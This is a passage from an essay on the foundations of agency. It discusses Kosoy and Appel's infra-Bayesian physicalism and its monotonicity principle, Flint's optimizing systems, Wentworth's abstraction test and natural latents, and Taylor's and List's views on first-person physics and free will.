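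The transform does not count copies of an agent that have the same history, and Kosoy thinks such a count has no clear meaning. Two servers running the agent in separate rooms seem to hold two copies, but if a single computer calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, it is hard to say whether it holds one copy or two.

To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps only the cases in which G's outputs match the policy and finds the worst expected loss among them. The robot that has read its own code can therefore consider a world in which program A returns Y. This creates no contradiction, because an output table is only a list and the robot does not derive A's output from A's code. The robot's joint belief determines what else changes with A's output, such as a predictor's guess.

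But the robot must not already have excluded the tables in which A returns Y. If it has, no cases remain for that option, and the worst loss among no cases is zero, so Y looks perfect. Kosoy's method therefore works only if the agent has no fixed opinion about its own future behaviour.

Someone might also run G on a history that never happened, which would give that copy false memories. An agent that allowed for this possibility could never trust its memory enough to learn. Kosoy and Appel therefore hold the agent responsible for its response to a history only if the universe also ran G on every earlier part of that history. They call this definition tentative. They prove that if the world does have a fixed channel, and nothing in it simulates the agent on histories that do not occur, a policy has the same expected loss as in the dualist theory.

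### Preferences about which programs run

If an agent's preferences were about particles, it would not know what it wanted after adopting a theory of fields. Kosoy and Appel avoid this by making the loss depend only on the output table and which programs are running, which all hypotheses share. A selfish agent wants the universe to run G with pleasant inputs. An agent that wants diamonds chooses a model of physics that defines them and wants the universe to run the calculations for histories that contain many diamonds, so it values a simulated diamond as much as any other.

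The agent cannot, however, effectively want a program not to run. Suppose it assigns a loss of 1 if the lamp's program is running and 0 if it is not. The transform always leaves open that the program is running, so the worst case is 1 even when the lamp ignores the output. Kosoy and Appel therefore require every loss function to obey the monotonicity principle, which says that for a given output table, the loss never rises when more programs run. In symbols, if α is contained in α′, then

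L(y, α) ≤ L(y, α′),

because a smaller α means that the physical facts settle more outputs.

Kosoy illustrates the principle with a selfish agent that has only two possible experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green one. The agent's loss must be at least as high when the universe runs neither experience as when it runs only one, and at least as high when it runs only one as when it runs both. However much the agent hates red rooms, it can't consider seeing one worse than never existing. More generally, death is the worst outcome for a selfish agent, and an extra copy of itself never makes things worse. For an unselfish agent, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about, and adding a separate world full of suffering never increases its loss.

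These consequences conflict with what most people think they prefer, since we can easily imagine lives worse than no life. Kosoy told Filan that the principle was the strangest and most controversial part of the framework. Kosoy and Appel suggest that people may not be perfect physicalists, that the formalism may be wrong, or that we should accept the consequences. They also suggest that someone who prefers death to torture may really expect an afterlife. But many people with that preference would deny having any such belief, so it seems more likely that something is wrong with the formalism.

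### Removing the monotonicity principle

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the principle, using mathematics that Kosoy devised. It replaces the original transform with a "conservative" one, which starts from the cases in which as few programs run as the hypothesis permits. Under the new transform, if the lamp ignores the program's output, the program is not running, and an agent can prefer that it not run. A selfish agent also has more freedom in how it values its copies, whereas the 2021 formula depended only on the best-off copy.

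The revised theory still requires knowledge of a computation's output to have a physical source. According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a hypothesis cannot include the fact that 7 × 9 is 63 unless something in the universe depends on it, for instance because someone has used a calculator or arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

The drawback of this change is that narrowing a hypothesis can now add a possibility, which never happens with the original transform. Suppose that the physical universe has only one possible history, and that a program returns 1 or 2. Under the conservative transform, an agent with no opinion about the output concludes that the program is not running. If the agent narrows its hypothesis to "the output is 1", it concludes that the program is running, which it had previously ruled out. Kosoy and Appel considered a similar repair in 2021 but rejected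 it because they expected this problem to interfere with learning.

Nobody has yet shown whether it does. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls the lack of a learning theory for physicalist agents the biggest remaining gap. Kosoy thinks the old principle still holds for learning, because an agent can learn that a program is running but can never become confident that a program is not running. The revision therefore allows an agent to prefer that a program not run, but the agent may be unable to find out whether it has succeeded.

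Kosoy has also sketched a treatment of quantum theory in which every measurable quantity has a definite value, distributed according to the usual quantum probabilities, and the agent has no fixed opinion about how the values are correlated. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* develops the sketch with examples and theorems, but calls the framework "still somewhat tentative".

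### The viewpoint agent and the others

Kosoy has said that agency is fundamental in one sense. Before we can do physics, we need to know what a physical theory is and how to tell true theories from false ones. Her answer refers to an agent that has hypotheses and compares policies, which she calls the viewpoint agent. She treats only this agent as fundamental. In her view, all other agents are programs that the universe runs and that are good at achieving low losses, and they are emergent, much as rocks are.

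Kosoy and Appel measure how good a program is by

g = −log p,

where p is the probability that a policy drawn at random from some baseline would do at least as well. If one random policy in 1,024 does as well, g is 10, using logarithms to base 2. Garrabrant's frames contain no such test, but the value of g depends on a loss function, a prior and a baseline, and someone has to choose these.

Whether another agent exists also depends on the viewpoint agent's beliefs, because the bridge transform is applied to a hypothesis. If a hypothesis includes the fact that a program returns 1, that fact automatically counts as settled by the physical world. Two agents with different knowledge might then disagree about which programs are running.

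Kosoy and Appel give a reason to expect agents to agree about the fact. When an agent learns it, the universe contains a record of it, because the agent is part of the universe. A second agent who knows that the first is a rational physicalist has to accept that if the first learns the fact, the physical world settles it. Kosoy also conjectures an analogue of Robert Aumann's theorem that agents with the same prior cannot knowingly disagree. Physicalist agents could share a prior in the required sense, but dualist agents do not, because each one's prior describes the world from its own position.

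The argument is plausible for facts that somebody in the universe has already learned. It does not show that the program was running before anyone learned its output, and two agents could still disagree about whether it was. Kosoy has not proved the theorem, so the framework's objectivity is still only a reasonable hope.

Even if all agents did agree, Kosoy's framework would make agency basic only in the definitional sense. She defines "the universe runs this program", and so "another agent", in terms of somebody's beliefs. But those beliefs can describe a universe without agents, and the mathematics doesn't rule one out. Kosoy argues that we cannot eliminate agency, because every hypothesis belongs to someone. Like Taylor's argument about reference, this applies only to descriptions of the universe.

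Computation has a better claim to be metaphysically basic in this theory. Kosoy now calls the theory "formal computational realism" and says it can be seen as a rejection of physicalism. She thinks a physical theory has no meaning until someone combines it with beliefs about computable mathematics. The viewpoint agent is a program, and it appears as an emergent program in other agents' hypotheses. Alice is fundamental in her own account of the world but emergent in Bob's, as a rock would be, so being fundamental in this sense cannot be an intrinsic property of Alice.

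## The objection that an agent is only an approximation

A physics-first theorist will say that Alice is emergent in her own account of the world as well as in Bob's. On this view, "agent" is a word like "temperature". Both words summarise what many particles are doing, and both work well in most conditions and badly in a few. A single molecule, for example, has no temperature. The robot that reads its own code and the two prisoners who think alike may be puzzling because "agent" no longer works as a summary in those cases.

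### Flint's warning about the agent model

Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, starts from the fact that the Earth's future depends mostly on some eight billion lumps of matter, namely people. This would be true whatever concepts we used. The agent model, with its observations, actions and separate environment, is one way to describe those lumps, and it omits how the eyes, muscles and brain work.

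Flint thinks the agent model is a good one, but he objects that people use hardly any other, so they cannot tell which features belong to people and which belong to the model. He compares them to someone who has modelled a refrigerator as an ideal heat pump so successfully that they forget the two are different. He also expects designers who believe they are agents deep down to build AI systems with that structure. The model would then describe those systems accurately, though it describes people only roughly.

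### Optimizing systems

Flint has also proposed a definition that doesn't separate agent from environment. He considers a whole closed system, including whatever does the optimizing. It is an optimizing system if it tends to move from any configuration in one set, the basin of attraction, into a smaller set of target configurations, and still gets there when disturbed on the way.

One of his examples is a computer that calculates the square root of 2. The program starts with a guess x and repeatedly replaces it with

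x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2),

which moves it down the slope of the function (x² − 2)². A guess of 1 becomes 1.004 and creeps up towards 1.4142. If someone breaks in while the program is running and overwrites the guess with 3, the next value is 2.916, and the program works its way back down. Few programs would survive such treatment. Flint says that any starting number will do, which is too generous. A guess of −1 heads for −1.4142, and a guess of 100 jumps to about −3,900 and then grows without limit. But every guess between 0.1 and 15 ends up at the right answer, so the basin is far larger than the target.

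A tree in a sealed plot of fertile ground is also an optimizing system. The target configurations are those that contain a full-grown tree, and the basin includes any stage of growth from a seed onwards. If we cut off a branch, the tree will have a different shape but still reach its full size. If we cut it down at the base, it can sprout a new trunk.

We can't divide the plot into a part that optimizes and a part that gets optimized. Even the DNA isn't a separate optimizer, because every cell has its own copy, changing a few copies makes little difference, and DNA does nothing without the cell around it. A robot that carries a vase to a shelf is easier to separate from its surroundings. It will cope if someone moves the vase, but a tiny change to its memory can stop it or send it to another shelf. Flint concludes that the split between agent and environment fits some optimizing systems much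 better than others. He therefore doesn't need the designated goals of Drescher's choice machine. He also doesn't need a variable that could serve as the decision, which Kenton and colleagues need before they can find an agent.

Flint also concludes that the question "Is this an optimizer?" may have no answer. Filan had asked whether a man's liver optimizes his income, since he would earn nothing without it. Flint replies that the man and the economy around him form an optimizing system, and that asking which organ does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

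The definition is broad enough to include a metal bar that is hot at one end, because the bar evens out its temperature from almost any starting state and does so again if someone reheats it. One commenter pointed out that we can make any system look like a powerful optimizer by describing it with extra variables that reset to zero at every step. This makes the basin as large as we like and leaves the target the same size. Somebody therefore has to choose which configurations to count, so the definition isn't pure physics. This weakness isn't unique to the definition, since a physicist who defines temperature also has to choose which details to average over.

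A bigger limitation is that Flint's definition doesn't explain what options an agent has. The definition relies on counterfactuals, since a tree that nobody cuts is robust only because it would have grown back if cut. The physics-first side has a good source of counterfactuals in the laws of motion, which give a future for every initial state, including states that never occur. There is therefore a consistent history in which someone felled the tree, and another in which the robot's memory held a different program. But the robot wanted to know what it could have done with the program it had, which the definition doesn't cover.

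### When a program is an agent

Unlike Flint, who offers an alternative to the agent model, John Wentworth keeps the model and asks when it is accurate. In *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory* (2020), he treats "this program is an agent" as an abstraction, a high-level description that omits low-level detail but still answers a certain class of questions correctly. The description is that the program's output maximizes some objective, given its input. It leaves out the loops, function calls and data structures that produce the output.

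Wentworth calls an abstraction valid if the low-level details of separate parts are independent given the high-level variables. For example, we can describe a distant star as a point with a mass, a position and a momentum. Once we know these for two stars that are far apart, learning about the plasma in one gives us almost no further information about the plasma in the other. The description would fail if an astronomer had to know about the flares on one star to predict the flares on another, but not if both stars flared on the same day by coincidence. It does fail for stars close enough to tear each other apart, so it is valid only for some questions.

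Garrabrant's coarse worlds also leave out details, but the user has to decide which ones are safe to drop. Wentworth's test is a proposal for how to decide.

### Two copies and one hidden bit

Wentworth applies the test to two copies of one program whose choices jointly determine the outcome, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the prisoners' program comes in two versions. Version 0 examines cooperation first and version 1 examines defection first, but they always return the same answer. Somebody tosses a fair coin and installs the chosen version on both machines:

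| First machine | Second machine | Actual probability | Probability if the machines were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 0 | Version 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Version 0 | Version 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Version 1 | Version 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Version 1 | Version 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The high-level description F records only which act the program returns for each input. This is the same for both versions, so F doesn't reveal how the coin landed. Let L₁ and L₂ be the versions on the two machines, and let H measure uncertainty in bits, so that a fair coin has H = 1. The dependence that remains between the machines is

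I(L₁; L₂ | F) = H(L₁ | F) + H(L₂ | F) − H(L₁, L₂ | F) = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

The pair has only one bit of uncertainty because the second version always matches the first. Someone who opened up one machine would therefore learn something about the other that the high-level description leaves out. If we describe one prisoner as a separate agent, the description fails Wentworth's test.

If a single box contains both prisoners, their details belong to the same part, so the test compares them only with things outside. If W is the weather, which has nothing to do with the coin, the dependence across the boundary is 1 + H(W) − (1 + H(W)) = 0. The box must also include the coin, because a technician's note of the result, if left outside, would carry the same bit. Wentworth therefore puts the source code in the box with the two copies.

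If the two prisoners are one agent with one output, that agent cooperates. A functional decision theorist would also cooperate, but Wentworth reaches this result by asking which description is accurate. He sees this change of question as the main attraction of the approach. Instead of asking "Is my decision process optimal?", we first fix what counts as optimal and then ask "Is it valid to describe me as maximizing this objective?" The approach also explains why an agent might want to act at random. If each machine tossed its own coin to choose a version, the dependence would vanish and a box around each prisoner would pass the test.

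Changing the question creates a problem that Wentworth doesn't discuss. He says that the system in the box must actually maximize something, so we can't draw a box around several copies of an arbitrary script and call it a maximizer. If the twins defect, the description "this pair maximizes its joint payoff" is false. A prisoner who is still deliberating can't use that description to guide her choice, because whether it is true depends on what she decides.

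### Two gaps that Wentworth admits

Wentworth's first worry is that the leak may not matter. Payoffs depend only on what the prisoners do, and both versions do the same thing, so the prisoners have no reason to care which version is running. He calls this gap embarrassing. It is hard to close, as the hidden bit illustrates, because a low-level detail can affect the payoffs only by changing the program's behaviour, and any such change already shows up in the high-level description.

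His tentative answer is that an agent should not know its own behaviour in advance, since that leads to the contradictions the robot faces. A prisoner who doesn't yet know what her program will return, but knows that the other machine runs the same code, has good evidence that the two acts will match. This is plausible, but it brings back the uncertainty about logical facts that he had hoped to postpone. He suspected that he could instead describe an intervention as discarding information about the agent's behaviour and replacing it, but he had not worked this out.

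The other gap concerns programs that behave alike without a common origin. Suppose two programmers who have never met write different code that computes the same function. The low-level details are independent, so each prisoner passes the test on its own, although the two will always act alike. A functional decision theorist would still treat them as making one decision. Wentworth defers to Demski, who argued that a theory for embedded agents should deal with behaviour that matches for a reason, and need not cover every case in which two agents happen to have the same code. If Demski is right, this gap is less serious than the first.

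### Summaries that different observers share

In later work Wentworth studied when different observers will arrive at the same high-level concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two things, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Each hidden variable has to account for everything that connects X₁ with X₂. Alice wants a guarantee that hers is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses. A natural latent is a variable that meets two conditions:

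- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given the variable.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone determines the variable, and so does X₂ alone.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can work out the temperature almost exactly from either of two well-separated chunks of the gas, and once we know it, the molecules in one chunk give us almost no further information about those in the other.

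Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice has her guarantee if and only if her variable is a natural latent. One direction is easy to see. Bob can use X₁ itself as his hidden variable, because X₁ trivially accounts for its own connection with X₂, and he can also use X₂, so Alice's variable must be a function of each. The result also holds approximately. In one example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the median result, and then repeats this. The second batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the first median, and the theorem implies that the coin's bias determines that median to within about 0.12 bits.

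In the twin case, the version number is an exact natural latent. We can learn it from either machine, and once we know it, examining one machine gives us no further information about the other. By the theorem, any summary that makes the machines independent must determine the version number. The summary "this program maximizes its payoff" doesn't determine it, so it could not have passed the test for one prisoner alone.

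This work strengthens the physics-first side because it explains why observers who differ in other ways would share a concept such as temperature. It doesn't show that "agent" is such a concept, though in simple cases something like it may be. For example, you might be able to infer a thermostat's setting from its records for either March or April, even if the two sets of records had little else in common. The setting is the closest thing the thermostat has to a goal. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob already assign the same probabilities to what they observe, and Wentworth and Taylor disagreed about where those probabilities come from.

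### Taylor's answer to Wentworth

In a comment on *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory*, Taylor observed that she and Wentworth were both relating high-level descriptions to low-level ones. Wentworth used third-person descriptions at both levels, while she used first-person ones. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theory is first-personal from the start because it assumes that "you" are choosing between options. We have to guess what other people expect from each act to apply it to them. Even the wording of decision problems is first-personal. The five-and-ten problem, for example, puts "you" in a room with two bills on "the" table, presumably the one in front of you.

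Taylor then made the same claim about physics. When we say that we can perceive physical things, we assume some relation between them and our observations. When we say that they are causes in Pearl's sense, we assume a relation between them and interventions, which she thinks are real and come from somebody's actions. She thinks it is hard, perhaps impossible, to fit choice into a third-person physics, and that trying to do so creates the paradox of free will. It might be possible to fit choice into a first-person physics.

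Wentworth replied that the comment had made much of her other writing clear to him, and called it a beautiful vision. But he was trying to remove exactly this first-person element, and first wanted a third-person interpretation of probability. Defining probability as the actual frequency of an event would qualify, but it covers too few cases. The usual extension is to imagine repeating a one-off experiment many times, but he did not think that was really third-person, since somebody has to do the imagining. He also hoped to ground utility maximization in selection processes, and expected this to take months.

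He needs that interpretation more than his examples with stars suggest, because independence is always relative to some assignment of probabilities. A technician who knows that the coin chose version 1 has no uncertainty about either machine, so for her the machines are independent and a box around one prisoner passes the test. Someone who gives version 1 a 90 per cent chance will find a leak of about 0.47 bits. If these probabilities are only beliefs, then whether the prisoners are one agent or two depends on whose beliefs are used, and the physics-first account of agents relies on the beliefs of an agent.

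Taylor is therefore right about what Wentworth's approach lacked. He was still working on it two years later, and AXRP's *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022) discusses where probabilities come from in a deterministic universe. But she has not shown that nobody can supply what was missing. Anyone can count how often a coin lands heads. A physicist can also describe the relation between a star and someone's observation of it in the third person, as light reaching an eye, even though Taylor takes that relation to make physics first-personal.

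### List's position: choice at a higher level

The philosopher Christian List, in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, accepts that agents consist of particles and may obey deterministic laws, but denies that this makes choice any less real. He argues that determinism is a property of a system at a particular level of description, and that a system can be deterministic at one level and not at another. He reaches this result without weakening the meaning of "could have done otherwise".

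A toy model shows how. Suppose a system has two possible microstates, a₁ and a₂, which are so similar that our higher-level theory counts both as the single macrostate A. The laws lead from a₁ to b and from a₂ to c, and the higher-level theory does distinguish b from c:

| Microstate now | Next microstate | Macrostate now | Next macrostate |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | b | A | B |
| a₂ | c | A | C |

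Each microstate has exactly one successor, but A has two. If A is a person's state of mind while she decides between tea and coffee, B can be her choosing tea and C her choosing coffee. Both are possible given A, even though the laws of physics allow only one future for each arrangement of her atoms.

List has an independent argument for taking the higher level seriously. Suppose a taxi driver takes him to Victoria Station one day, and another takes him to King's Cross the next. A physicist would struggle to find anything in common between the particles in the two journeys. But the journeys are easy to explain if each driver understood where List wanted to go and decided to take him there. All the sciences of human behaviour explain people this way, as agents who choose among options. List thinks that if our best explanations need something, and it is compatible with the rest of science,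 we should provisionally accept that it exists. Physicists accept electrons on the same grounds, and people accept that unemployment exists even though it doesn't appear in quantum mechanics.

### Whether the open choice is only ignorance

The obvious objection is that A seems to have two successors only because we have not looked closely enough. The system is in either a₁ or a₂, and either way its future is settled. The biologist Jerry Coyne makes this objection in *Once more* (2019), on his site Why Evolution Is True. He argues that a person making a decision is in one physical state, and that it makes no difference whether a different physical state could have given her the same state of mind. A reader there defended List by suggesting that only the description is indeterministic, not the thing it describes, but List holds that the thing described is indeterministic too.

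List has three answers. First, macro-level indeterminism means, by definition, that one macrostate does not determine the next, and facts about microstates cannot contradict this. Second, he denies that we use the higher level because of ignorance. As he told Nautilus, meteorologists leave out individual molecules because they want to explain patterns in the weather, and they would do so even if they could track every molecule. Third, there may be no lowest level. List and Marcus Pivato have described a consistent, though hypothetical, world with infinitely many levels that alternate between deterministic and indeterministic, so the world as a whole could not be called either.

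The first answer is correct, but it doesn't settle whether this is the kind of possibility we wanted to know about. Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, grants that List's model is consistent and presses this point with an example. A machine fires atoms one at a time at a slit. A red light comes on if the atom passes through, and a green light comes on if it hits the surround. The physics is deterministic, but tiny variations affect where each atom goes, so at the level of lights and switches either colour can follow a firing. Now suppose a detector has measured an atom after its release, and we know that it will pass through the slit. It seems wrong to say that the green light could still come on this time.

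Wright thinks the same holds for people. Suppose you believe you could visit a friend in Manchester on Saturday, but you stay in London. If determinism is true, the atoms of your body could not have been anywhere else. You can't go to Manchester without your atoms, so you could not have gone.

List can reply that "the green light could come on" is about this kind of firing and remains true whatever one atom does. This is a fair reading, but a person who is deliberating cares about her own case, and the general reading is useful to her only while she does not know which microstate she is in. So List is right that ignorance is not the reason for describing people at a higher level, but his critics seem right that an agent needs some ignorance to use the possibilities List finds at that level.

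Another critic, Gideon Rosen, asked whether the options in theories of behaviour might be merely options the agent believes she has. List answers that decision theorists already distinguish the options a person has from the ones she considers. A diner who never turns to the second page of the menu could still have ordered from it. This answers Rosen well by showing that an option can exist without anyone imagining it, but it doesn't explain what "could have ordered" means if the behaviour of the diner's atoms meant she was never going to turn the page.

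The toy model doesn't distinguish choice from chance either, since A could equally be a state of the weather. List therefore also requires that the agent intend the act she performs and that the intention make the difference, so that in the most similar situations without it she would not have performed the act. The model shows only that such a choice could exist alongside deterministic physics.

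The same model looks worse under Wentworth's test. If a₁ and a₂ are equally likely, the macrostate A leaves out exactly one bit, and that bit determines whether B or C comes next. List sees an open choice here, but someone who wants to predict the next macrostate would see a summary that omits something important. Both can be right, because a summary may explain the general pattern of people's behaviour without predicting each act.

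List's account also gives less support than it seems to for the claim that the robot could act differently. Many different arrangements of matter can run program A, so the program is already a higher-level description. But every one of those arrangements returns X on the inputs the robot received, so only one act is possible at the level of programs. List could move up to a psychological level that ignores most of the code, where "a robot with these beliefs and goals" might have more than one possible next act. But he accepts that an agent would not have free will in his sense if our best theory of its psychology were deterministic, and a robot that has read its code and worked out the result has such a theory of itself.

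### Which claims survive

The objection is strongest against the claim that agents are metaphysically basic. Flint's tree pursues a target without containing a separate agent, and on Wentworth's test two prisoners can be one agent or two depending on how their software was installed. The ultimate constituents of the world should not depend on how software was installed. Taylor could still defend the claim if physics were first-personal, but her argument shows only that people learn about physical things by observing and acting on them. The objection also counts against treating the split between agent and environment as essential to every agent.

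The definitional claim is harder to dismiss. Wentworth's test uses probabilities, and until he has a third-person account of them, his definition of an agent may depend on what some agent believes. Flint's definition needs someone to choose the configurations and the targets. This suggests that the physics-first side hasn't finished its definitions, but it doesn't show that it never will, or that every physical term has to get its meaning from observation and action.

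Models that take agents as given, such as Cartesian frames, are unaffected. But someone using a frame now has a reason to ask whether its boundary leaves out an important connection, as a box around one twin may. Flint, Wentworth and List don't help her specify the agent's options. Flint and Wentworth describe systems that reach targets or maximize objectives but don't define what else those systems could have done, and List takes the options from the sciences of behaviour.
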